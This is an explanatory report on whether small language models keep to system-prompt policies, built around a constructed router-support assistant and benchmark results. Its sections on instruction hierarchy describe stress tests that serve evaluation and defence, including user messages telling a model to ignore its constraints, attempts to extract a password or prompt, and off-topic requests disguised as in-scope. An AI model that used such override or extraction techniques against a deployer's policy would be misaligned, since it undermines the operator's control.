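# Keeping small instruction-tuned language models within system-prompt policies, and testing whether they stay there

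## What is a system-prompt policy, and what counts as drifting from it?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a language model to govern the whole conversation. Companies use system prompts to turn a general-purpose model into a particular product, such as a language tutor or a help desk for one brand of appliance. The policy is the set of rules in that text about what the product may discuss, what tone and format it should use, and which sources it may draw on.

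Nothing in the software forces the model to follow the policy. The model has learned from training examples to act on such text, and it usually does. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) points out that lawmakers can regulate the text of a system prompt, but that doing so does not guarantee the behaviour the text is supposed to produce. The same is true for a developer who writes the text. What follows covers how large this gap is for small models and how a developer could measure it.

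### Tokens, turns and roles

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given a sentence that breaks off before naming the US president of 2006. It supplied the name, then continued with executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. That training begins with instruction tuning, in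 which developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. Some new models are still base models, including the research institute Ai2's small Olmicro models, described in Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026). A developer would have to tune them before a system prompt could do much.

A conversation with an instruction-tuned model is a series of turns, each consisting of a user's message and the model's reply. The software gives every message a role. The developer's text, which the user normally never sees, has the system role, the user's messages have the user role, and the model's replies have the assistant role. A fixed format called the chat template joins all of these into the one string of tokens that the model reads. The model is also trained on an instruction hierarchy, which means it should follow system instructions over user instructions when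 they conflict.

### What "small" means, and why developers choose it

In this report, a small model is an instruction-tuned model with up to about 15 billion parameters. This cutoff is a convention and applies to the total number of parameters the model stores.

Product names can mislead about a model's size. Google offers its Gemma 4 family in five sizes, of which E2B, E4B and 12B count as small here. The "E" stands for "effective", because the number leaves out the large lookup tables in the two smallest models. Google estimates that these two need 11.4 and 17.9 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, including 20% for overhead, which works out at roughly 5 and 8 billion stored parameters. The 26B A4B version doesn't count as small, because the hardware must hold all 26 billion parameters even though the model uses only 4 billion to produce each token. The same applies to Alibaba's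 Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an extreme case that uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token (Constantin, 2026, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*).

Developers also use Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and the same test of total size applies to each version. Newer releases do not always come in small sizes. For example, the Qwen3.8 model that Alibaba released to the public in August 2026 has 27 billion parameters, according to Yicai's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026).

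The reasons for choosing a small model are mostly practical. Google notes that models with more parameters cost more in processing, memory and power. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks E4B to 4.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page says that E2B and E4B can run completely offline on phones and on hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi. A company that runs the model on its own machines pays no outside provider per message, and its customers' messages need not leave the building. Demand for local models extends beyond the smallest ones: Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, covers a new open model from the company Thinking Machines that is aimed at laptops. On Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date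 among models of known size, and those over 100 billion for 1%, as Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) relates. (That count takes in every kind of model, including many that do not chat.)

Google acknowledges that its smaller models are less capable, but says they may be sufficient for a given task. They may or may not be sufficient for following several written rules throughout a conversation.

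### A router maker's support assistant

A constructed example will serve throughout. A company that makes home routers puts a small model on its support page. The system prompt contains the product manual and five rules:

1. Discuss only the company's own routers.
2. Keep a formal tone and use no exclamation marks.
3. Stay under 120 words.
4. State only what the supplied manual says.
5. When the manual does not answer the question, refer the customer to a person.

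The first rule sets the scope, meaning the requests that the policy allows the model to answer. Two numbers measure how well the model keeps to it: the in-scope acceptance rate is the share of permitted requests that the model answers, and the out-of-scope refusal rate is the share of forbidden or off-topic requests that it declines. Both are needed because an assistant that declined everything would score 100% on refusal but be useless. If a customer asks whether the router will work on a boat and the manual never mentions boats, the question is still in scope, so the model should give a referral under the fifth rule rather than a flat refusal.

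The rules also differ in how easy they are to check. A few lines of code can count words and exclamation marks, but a person or another model has to read both the reply and the manual to decide whether the reply strayed from it. Formality is a matter of degree, so two careful readers may disagree about it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) deal with this by counting an instruction as a "guardrail" only if it allows an objective pass or fail. They include an instruction to respond only in English but exclude one to respond humorously. The ban on exclamation marks would meet their standard, but the requirement for a formal tone would not.

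Rules can also conflict. If the manual's procedure for a factory reset takes fifteen steps, a complete answer may not fit into 120 words, and the policy doesn't indicate which rule takes priority.

### What real system prompts contain

Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 guardrails, or rules, per prompt in a collection from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish custom assistants, and HuggingChat, a free service with a similar feature. One prompt, which casts the model as a duck named Carlos in Baltimore's harbour, contains seven, including a ban on human language and a secret the model may reveal only if given one exact phrase. The average is probably too high for assistants in general because the researchers discarded prompts with no identifiable guardrail, though they also removed extremely long prompts, which has the opposite effect.

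Prompts from commercial vendors are much longer and mostly concern other things. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. They split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and used a simple keyword classifier to assign each block to one function.

| Function of the block | Share of classified words |
| --- | --- |
| Tools and protocol | 58.0% |
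| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal and intellectual property | 2.1% |
| Defence against injected instructions | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

The most strongly worded lines follow the same pattern. Among lines with markers such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about tool use, 468 about formatting and style, 229 about accuracy and invented content, and 56 about harmful content.

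These percentages are rough. The classifier was right on 35 of the 48 blocks checked. Most of the texts are leaks or reconstructions that nobody can verify, and the percentages can change greatly depending on which text is used. For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues compared the prompt Anthropic publishes with a leaked version. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words, with 34.5% on safety and 17.1% on tools. The leaked ones averaged about 20,200 words, with 8.9% on safety and 57.2% on tools. The researchers also concede that word counts are a poor measure of importance, because one sentence can contain a decisive rule.

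The corpus is an imperfect guide to products like the router assistant, which has no tools. Coding agents and autonomous agents, where tool instructions exceed 80% of the words, raise the average. The most similar prompts are the 99 for narrow or embedded assistants, which average 1,368 words and have the highest proportion of prohibitions among their instructions (36.9%). Still, most of what developers write into a system prompt seems to be operational, so testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests leaves most of a typical policy untested.

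Conflicts like the one between the length limit and the fifteen-step reset look common too. Patsakis and colleagues found requests for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of the 407 files, though the two can coexist if they apply to different situations.

### Four ways to fail

A violation is a single reply that breaks at least one rule in force. Mu and colleagues describe a real case in which a system prompt set up an assistant to write sales emails and told it not to engage with other topics. A user who could not work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription asked it for a cold email to Tim Cook about the problem. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, wrote the email, while the much larger GPT-4o declined and explained its purpose. One such reply proves that the failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens takes more than one example.

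Drift is a change in the adherence rate, the share of replies without a violation, so a single reply can't show it. Suppose the router company samples many conversations and finds that 96% of first replies follow the policy but only 81% of tenth replies do. The assistant is then drifting over turns. If the rate is instead 96% at every turn, there is no drift, but violations still add up. If they are independent, the chance that a ten-turn conversation contains at least one is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, and many of the customers affected would see the violation late in the conversation. This assistant's adherence rate is 96% counted by replies and 66% counted by whole conversations, so a rate means little unless its unit is stated.

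Drift can also occur after release, when the adherence rate changes from one month to another. The parameters of a downloaded model do not change on their own, but someone may have edited the prompt, replaced the manual or installed a new version of the model. Prompt edits can be large. Across twelve dated releases of the prompt that Anthropic publishes for its Sonnet models, Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed from one release to the next. Prompts also go out of date without being edited, because they contain dates, web links and version numbers. Finally, customers may have started asking different questions, for example about a new router, and the adherence rate can then fall even though the assistant would answer every old question as before. Running the same set of test questions each month separates this last cause from the others.

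A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the supplied sources do not support. Some hallucinations also violate the policy, but either failure can occur without the other, as the router assistant shows. "Off-policy" in the table means outside the written policy. In reinforcement learning, where a policy is an agent's strategy for choosing actions, the word instead describes training data that another model generated.

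| | On-policy | Off-policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | The assistant gives the reset procedure correctly from the manual. | The assistant correctly explains how to reset a competitor's router. |
| False | The assistant repeats a misprint in the manual and gives the wrong reset time. | The assistant invents a default password that appears nowhere in the manual. |

One awkward case is when the model tells a customer a true fact about the company's router that it learned in training but that the manual omits. The customer gets correct help, but the reply still breaks the fourth rule and counts as a hallucination because the manual does not support it. A strict definition is defensible here because the company can only tell such an answer from an invented one by checking the router itself.

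Either the fourth or the fifth rule is enough to make the invented password a violation. Many system prompts have neither rule. If this policy had neither, the invented password would move to the left-hand column. The reply would still lock the customer out, but it would break no rule because it is formal, concise and about the company's own router.

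## How does a system prompt act on a small model?

The router company's five rules reach the model only as text. When a customer asks whether the router will work on a boat, the support page's software puts the rules and the manual in a system message and the question in a user message. The chat template joins the two messages into one string, with markers between them, and a program called a tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are the model's entire input.

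Because the model writes its reply one token at a time, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If *c* is the input and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are the tokens of a reply, the probability of that reply is

*P*(reply | *c*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The policy is part of *c*, so it can affect the reply only by changing these probabilities. Suppose a customer asks how to reset a competitor's router (the figures are invented). Without the policy, the reply has a 70% chance of starting with "To", as in "To reset it, hold down the button", and a 5% chance of starting with "I", as in "I can only help with our own routers". With the policy, the chance of "To" falls to 10% and the chance of "I" rises to 85%. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, one reply in ten still starts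 with "To", and after that word reset instructions are far more likely than a refusal. Software that always takes the most probable token would start every reply to this question with "I", but if the question were worded differently, "To" might again be the most probable token.

A developer who wants something to compare the reply with the rules has to build that check separately.

### One policy, two templates

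Templates differ between model families and sometimes within one. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes a template with a system role, in which every turn opens with a marker and the role's name and closes with another marker. Google says Gemma 3 supports only two roles, user and model, so the developer's text goes at the start of the first user turn. In an example from Google's *與 Gemma 對話*, that turn begins with an instruction to reply only like a pirate, followed by a blank line and the user's question.

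For the router assistant, the two templates produce these strings, read from top to bottom:

| Gemma 4 | Gemma 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Marker that opens a turn, then the word "system" | Marker that opens a turn, then the word "user" |
| The five rules and the manual | The five rules and the manual |
| Marker that closes the turn | A blank line |
| Marker that opens a turn, then the word "user" | (nothing) |
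| The question about the boat | The question about the boat |
| Marker that closes the turn | Marker that closes the turn |
| Marker that opens a turn, then the word "model" | Marker that opens a turn, then the word "model" |

The reply begins after the last marker. Both strings contain the same policy text, but in the Gemma 3 version the company's rules and the customer's question both have the user role, and only a blank line separates them. A model that had learned to rank system text above user text could not apply that ranking here. It could tell the rules from the question only by wording and position. Google says in an older page, *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, that it had not trained the models on system instructions, but that they can follow instructions placed in the user turn.

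### When the serving software uses the wrong template

Developers rarely see the finished string, because the program that serves the model applies the template for them. One such program is Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer. In the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user who had noticed odd behaviour compared the template inside a Gemma 4 file with the one Ollama was using. The file contained the full template, but the copy Hugging Face served to Ollama was only 159 bytes long and covered little more than the system text, a user message and the marker for the reply. Another participant thought the most likely cause was Hugging Face's conversion of the template from one template language to another.

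That short template still writes a system turn, so the router rules would reach the model. It doesn't handle tools, images or thinking mode (intermediate reasoning before the reply). Nobody in the thread measured whether adherence changed.

Other faults could do more damage. A template with no place for system text would drop the policy without an error message, and the assistant would act as a general chatbot even though the company's configuration file still listed five rules. A template for a different model family would include the rules, but between markers that didn't indicate system text in this model's training. A developer can catch both faults by printing the final string and reading it, which is worth doing before concluding that the model is at fault.

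### Where the priority comes from

Models learn from examples to give system messages priority, so that priority is open to error and manipulation. People often compare it to privileges on a computer, but Mu and colleagues point out that those are programmed into the operating system, which stops an ordinary user from changing an administrator's files.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its order of priority as system messages, then user messages, then the earlier conversation, then tool output. According to Mu and colleagues, the OpenAI team trained models to follow the hierarchy with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model an input with the desired reply and adjust the model's parameters to make that reply more probable. The desired reply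 might, for instance, follow the system message when the user has asked for something else. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and developers adjust the parameters to favour the ones that score well.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used supervised training examples in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. In one, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message asks what would happen if humans could live forever. The correct reply is the single word "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality.

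Later developers have also trained models to rank messages by role. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) mentions two 2026 projects that train this ranking with reinforcement learning. It also mentions OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which learned to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. Little is publicly known about this part of most other models' training.

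Training makes certain replies more probable after certain strings. Neither method gives the model an explicit ranking of roles, and a model can learn to produce those replies without learning to tell the roles apart.

### Shortcuts that look like obedience

Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model to distinguish the developer's role from the user's. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's hierarchy work, then gave it system prompts that required a refusal in some situation, such as a finance assistant that must not recommend specific investments. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore the constraints, either in the user's message or at the end of the system prompt. A model that distinguishes roles should refuse in the first case and comply in the second, because the developer has lifted the rule. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time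 in the first case and 99.2% in the second, compared with 100% and 74% before fine-tuning. The training seems to have taught the model to react to the sentence regardless of who wrote it. A test that put the sentence only in user messages would have missed this, because the model would have scored almost perfectly.

The main experiments used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 has no system role either, so the researchers added one to its template. They trained the models on about 2,300 harmless examples like the one about immortality, then tested them as password checkers against users trying to get in or to extract the prompt. The tuned Llama model resisted 90% of the attacks in one set but only 33% in two others. It had learned to recognise types of task, so it tended to do a grammar check when a user asked for one, because grammar checks had often appeared in system messages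 during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the output barely changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the two low scores to 96% and 72%.

The improved Llama model still relied on a second shortcut, which matters more to anyone writing a system prompt. It did well when the key instruction stood at the very start, but when general sentences, such as one telling the model that it is an AI assistant, came before the instruction, performance on one attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Placing the same sentences after the instruction did much less harm. To separate the effect of distance from that of meaning, the researchers inserted filler with no content and, in another run, changed only the position numbers that mark where each token stands. In both cases, the instruction became less effective as its distance from the start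 grew. The researchers think the model gave special weight to whatever came first and treated everything after it, including both rules and user text, equally.

This is a reason for the router company to try putting the five rules before the manual, which could otherwise push them thousands of tokens from the start. The effect may not carry over to other models, though, because Wang and colleagues found it in models they had tuned to treat all user text as data. The original Llama model resisted at most 10% of the attacks, so extra sentences had little resistance to weaken. Running the same test questions with both orders would show whether the order matters for a particular model.

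### Position, role and label

Moving an instruction into the system prompt changes its position in the string, the role of the message that carries it, and any label that names its source, all at once. Laddha and colleagues varied these separately. Each of their 1,080 scenarios contains up to five conflicting instructions, such as five ways of capitalising the same field name, and they used code to check which one each reply followed. They tested 14 open models, nine of them small, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of conflicts in which the model followed an instruction in the system message rather than a later one.

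| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 29.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B (not small) | does not apply | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss 120B (not small) | does not apply | 75.7% |

The gpt-oss results fit the training those models had, but the models also differ from Qwen in chat format, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The percentages leave out replies that followed none of the competing instructions. With those included, gpt-oss 20B drops to 34.6% and the 120B model to 51.0%.

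When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, every model followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and Qwen 3 usually followed the later one. Placing a rule first may therefore help it prevail over other text in the same system prompt, but on these models it gives little protection against the customer's next message. Order may also decide conflicts within the policy, so if the 120-word limit comes before a rule to give every step of a procedure, the model will probably follow the limit.

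The system role did not help the Qwen models. Laddha and colleagues sent the same text, with the same label, once as a system message and once at the start of a user message. The system version won less often, by 5 to 38 percentage points on Qwen 3 and 5 to 25 on Qwen 3.5. Tools may explain part of the gap. The templates write tool descriptions into the system turn, so the instruction was next to them in the system version and after them in the user version. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, no model showed this loss. The router assistant also has no tools and is closer to those tasks.

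Placing the system message last, after the competing instruction, increased how often Qwen 3 followed it over that instruction by 20 to 48 points, but the model followed it more than half the time in only 3 of 10 configurations. Qwen 3.5's template doesn't allow this placement because it accepts a system message only at the start. Whichever instruction the model followed, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged about it, so a customer would seldom learn from the reply that the model had not followed a rule.

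### The same rules in a different message

A system prompt can become less effective even when nothing contradicts it. Mu and colleagues showed this with System-IFEval, which they built from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, such as a minimum number of sections. They split each test case into a task and its constraints. One version puts the constraints in the system message and the task in the user message. The other puts both in the user message, constraints first, with the same wording, so the versions differ only in placement.

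Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint in 77.9% of cases when the constraints were in the user message and in 66.6% when they were in the system message. This 11-point drop was the largest among the six ready-made models. GPT-4o fell from 84.3% to 78.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by less than half a point. A version of Llama 3 8B tuned on realistic system prompts did slightly better with the constraints in the system message (59.6% against 56.0%), which suggests that the usual drop comes from a lack of such training. A developer who tests a rule by typing it into a chat window may therefore see the model follow it more often than it will in the finished product, where the rule is in the system message.

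IHEval, from Zhang and colleagues, adds cases where instructions openly conflict. It has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, each with three settings. In the reference setting, everything is in one user message. In the aligned setting, the instructions are spread over the roles but agree. In the conflict setting, instructions in a lower-ranking message are incompatible with those in a higher-ranking one, and the model should follow the higher-ranking message. The table shows scores for the single-turn task on formatting rules, the task closest to a written policy.

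| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.7% | 71.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 71.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58.1% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o (not small) | 89.0% | 85.6% | 49.5% |

The change from reference to aligned agrees with System-IFEval for three of the four small models, but this isn't independent confirmation because this task also draws on IFEval. Across all nine tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 81.3%, 55.6% and 11.3%, but two tool-use tasks, on which it scored 7.9% and zero, pulled its aligned average down considerably. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence of the pattern than of how the models a developer would download today perform.

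Zhang and colleagues also varied how strictly they worded the instructions. In a translation task where the system and user instructions conflicted, the average score was 28.3% when both were worded mildly. It rose to 50.6% when the system message demanded the translation and nothing else. It fell to 10.4% when only the user's instruction was strict, though a model that followed the hierarchy would have ignored that strictness.

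### When the user asks for the opposite

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest form of the conflict. It combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints. Each constraint appeared once in the system message and once in the user's request, for a total of 1,200 test cases. In one case, the system message requires at least ten sentences, and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. Two of the six models were small, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

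When given only one constraint, Qwen followed it 86.4% of the time and Llama 80.3%. When the user's message contradicted the system message, Qwen followed only the system constraint in 10.1% of cases and Llama in 6.8%. Adding an instruction to the system message to always follow the constraint raised these figures to 11.8% for Qwen and 10.8% for Llama. Longer and more natural prompts made little difference for Qwen, and the best result for either model in any arrangement was 18.2%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 16.4%, so size alone did not fix the problem. GPT-4o mini had the best average, at 45.8%.

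These numbers are close to what Laddha and colleagues later found for Qwen 3, and the later work helps to explain them. Geng and colleagues always put the system constraint first and the user's constraint in a later message, so a model that favoured the latest message would also score near zero. Whatever the cause, the model usually breaks the company's rule. But the 10% figure doesn't estimate the router assistant's adherence rate, because few customers demand the exact opposite of a formatting rule. It applies to those who do, for instance by asking for a full explanation of at least 500 words.

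Stating the ranking in the prompt helps only in some forms. When Zhang and colleagues explained the whole hierarchy in a paragraph at the top of the system message, a 70-billion-parameter Llama's average score on conflicting instructions rose from 14.0% to 17.1%, but GPT-4o did worse on several tasks. Laddha and colleagues had more success when they gave every instruction a number and told the model that the lower number wins. Qwen 3.5 9B obeyed this rule in 72.5% of the replies that followed one of the instructions, and in 91.2% with thinking on. When they also counted replies that followed neither instruction, their data ruled out 95% reliability for every model, even with only two ranks.

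Geng and colleagues also compared the system role with ordinary social authority. They put both constraints into one user message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, or one to 90% of surveyed experts and the other to a minority. They balanced the order and attribution of the constraints in these social tests, so a model that ignored the attribution would score about 50%. Among replies that satisfied exactly one constraint, Qwen followed the one attributed to the CEO 54.0% of the time and the one attributed to the majority of experts 65.8%, compared with 14.4% for the one in the system message. The researchers conclude that social cues influence models more than roles do. The 50% baseline makes that comparison less striking, since Qwen showed a real preference for the majority but hardly any for the CEO.

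A model's default behaviour can also look like compliance. When both constraints were in the user message and neither had priority, Qwen strongly favoured answers under 50 words, and Llama favoured answers over 300. If the router company chose this Qwen model, its replies might stay under 120 words even without the third rule. Running the same questions with that rule deleted would show how much of the brevity comes from the policy.

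## How well do small models stay within an assigned scope?

A customer can also ask for something outside the router assistant's scope without contradicting any rule, such as help with a tax form. The model should decline such a request under the first rule.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) tested how well 20 open-weight models, 11 of them small, stay within an assigned scope.

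### 21 assistants and three kinds of question

The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a banking helper, a travel booking bot and a medical appointment scheduler. These prompts are much more detailed than the router company's one-line scope rule. BankHelper's prompt describes its role, lists what it may and may not do, gives a sentence for declining requests outside balance inquiries, card activation and general banking questions, and includes sample replies.

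Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked. It also received 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as astronomy, law and nutrition. Each off-topic question appeared both in plain form and reworded to look in-scope. The researchers ran every test in English, Chinese and Hindi.

Every assistant was given the same plain off-topic questions. The researchers used a model to discard relevant questions, but it compared each question with only one randomly chosen assistant, so a few may be in scope for other assistants.

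The benchmark's score combines the in-scope acceptance rate *A* with the average *R* of the two out-of-scope refusal rates:

score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

The score is the harmonic mean of *A* and *R*, which stays close to the lower of the two, and a model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores zero. Qwen-3 1.7B, with thinking turned off, accepted 81.62% of in-scope questions (*A*) and refused 18.53% of the plain off-topic questions and 0.95% of the reworded ones. *R* is the average of the two refusal rates, (18.53 + 0.95) / 2 = 9.74. The score is therefore 2 × 81.62 × 9.74 / (81.62 + 9.74) = 17.40, whereas an ordinary average of *A* and *R* would have given 45.68.

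Acceptance here means only that the model did not refuse. If BankHelper wrongly answers a question about card activation, the answer still counts as accepted.

### The small models' results

The table gives the English results for the small models without thinking.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 73.83% | 36.69% | 2.20% | 30.78 |
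| Qwen-3 1.7B | 81.62% | 18.53% | 0.95% | 17.40 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 98.48% | 59.57% | 9.10% | 50.92 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 87.52% | 98.96% | 45.95% | 79.28 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 95.90% | 98.64% | 16.35% | 71.89 |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 67.24% | 35.06% | 40.95% | 48.56 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.14% | 83.74% | 27.75% | 70.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |
| Ministral 8B | 74.95% | 70.09% | 5.99% | 50.47 |
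| Gemma 3 12B | 93.33% | 39.37% | 10.78% | 39.53 |

Only three of the ten models refused more than 80% of the plain off-topic questions, and none refused even half of the reworded ones. The best commercial models did far better, with Claude Opus 4.1 scoring 97.45 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 97.09.

Very small models did badly, but above about 4 billion parameters, size predicts scores poorly. Qwen-3 8B outscored both the 14B version and the 235B version, which scored 77.77. It did so because it refused nearly half of the reworded questions, though it also refused one in eight in-scope questions. The three models with 8 billion parameters scored from 23.84 to 79.28, so which company trained the model seems to matter more than moderate differences in size.

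Results can differ a lot between languages. Qwen-3 8B refused about 99% of plain off-topic questions in English, Chinese and Hindi. The 4B version refused 59.57% in English, 82.32% in Chinese and 93.69% in Hindi, but its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 98.48% in English to 93.33% in Chinese and 84.48% in Hindi. Phi-4-mini accepted fewer than half of the in-scope questions in Hindi. The rates are a better guide than the paper's overall scores, because some of the Chinese and Hindi scores don't match the rates (Gemma 3 12B has a score of 13.90 in Chinese, but the formula gives 38.9).

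All these figures describe single questions to models as released. Lei and colleagues also found that models usually refused less often after answering one reworded question, and they tried reminders and fine-tuning as remedies. Yunis and Huo (2026) found in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* that fine-tuning with varied examples of irrelevant questions can keep a model to its topic.

### Does reasoning help?

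Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models worse at declining off-topic questions. The Qwen-3 models they tested averaged 58.09 without thinking and 44.17 with it. The researchers suggest that a chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to justify answering. But only the first average includes the 235B model, and without that model it drops to 55.28.

Thinking had opposite effects on two Qwen-3 models. The 8B model's score fell from 79.28 to 42.12 with thinking, while the 4B model's rose from 50.92 to 78.74. A likely explanation is that the researchers set up the comparisons differently. According to the paper's list of exact model names, they used two separately trained models for the 4B and 30B sizes, one that thinks and one that doesn't. For the other sizes, they switched thinking on and off in a single model.

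| Qwen-3 size | What the researchers compared | Thinking off | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | One model in two modes | 30.78 | 12.31 |
| 1.7B | One model in two modes | 17.40 | 3.80 |
| 8B | One model in two modes | 79.28 | 42.12 |
| 14B | One model in two modes | 71.89 | 49.39 |
| 32B (not small) | One model in two modes | 71.61 | 34.17 |
| 4B | Two separate models | 50.92 | 78.74 |
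| 30B (not small) | Two separate models | 65.10 | 88.64 |

Turning on thinking made all five models that had a switch score lower and answer more off-topic questions. The results don't show that reasoning has this effect in general, since both of the separately trained thinking models, at 4B and 30B, scored higher than their non-thinking counterparts. They also don't show that reasoning caused those higher scores, because the models in each pair differ in the rest of their training too. A developer therefore has to test the exact model version and mode the product will use.

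### Requests nearer the boundary

An astronomy exam question has little to do with banking. The router assistant will more often get requests close to the limits of its scope, such as a question about a competitor's router or a complaint about an internet contract.

*Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow lists of permitted and forbidden behaviour for eight invented organisations. The car company's assistant, for example, may discuss safety ratings but may not mention other manufacturers. The seven models in the main results correctly handled at least 97.5% of straightforward permitted requests, but they correctly declined only 13.0% to 39.6% of straightforward forbidden requests and 3.3% to 20.5% of disguised ones.

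GPT-5 had the lowest rate on straightforward forbidden requests, 13.0%, although it refused 98.38% of plain off-topic questions in OffTopicEval. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Choi and colleagues required an explicit refusal as well as a reply that broke no rule. A polite redirection to the company's own cars would fail without a refusal. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that success on distant topics is a poor predictor of success on nearby ones. The smallest model in those results has 27 billion parameters, so the gap for small models is unknown.

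Some requests are also only partly in scope. A customer might ask in one message how to reset the company's router and a competitor's router, and the right reply answers only the question about the company's router. OffTopicEval has no category for such requests because each of its questions is either wholly in scope or wholly out of scope.

Requests that involve more than one policy may be common. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 human-labelled cases from working chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. They then wrote 900 such requests for 30 invented companies and listed what the reply to each request had to provide and avoid. Nine models, mostly flagships such as GPT-5.5, handled 33.1% of the requests wrongly. Five of the models were also given each requirement separately. Their error rates were 2.42% to 4.15% on the separate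 requirements and 15.89% to 49.33% on the combined requests. A wrong reply usually either left out something it should have provided or included something it should have withheld, but not both.

Newer small models are mostly missing from this research. The leaderboard in the *OffTopicEval* code repository (declare-lab, 2025) dates from October 2025 and has no entries for Gemma 4, the small Qwen 3.5 models or Nemotron 3 Nano. The studies of invented organisations and combined requests do not fill this gap either. No OffTopicEval scores have been published for these models, so a developer who picks one would have to run the benchmark, whose data and code are public.

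### Why a refusal rate alone misleads

Suppose the router company's assistant refuses 90% of off-topic questions and 10% of in-scope ones. After the company adds a stricter sentence to the prompt, the assistant refuses 97% of off-topic questions but also 25% of in-scope ones. The company would miss the second increase if it repeated only the off-topic questions.

When an assistant starts refusing more off-topic questions, it may have become better at telling them from in-scope ones, or it may simply be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate these two explanations. In this theory, each question gets a score for how off-topic it looks. The scores for in-scope and off-topic questions form two overlapping bell curves, and the assistant refuses any question that scores above a threshold.

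Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of off-topic questions that the assistant refuses, and *FA* the false-alarm rate, the share of in-scope questions that it refuses. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is zero when the assistant refuses both kinds of question equally often. The response criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower *c* means more refusals of both kinds of question.

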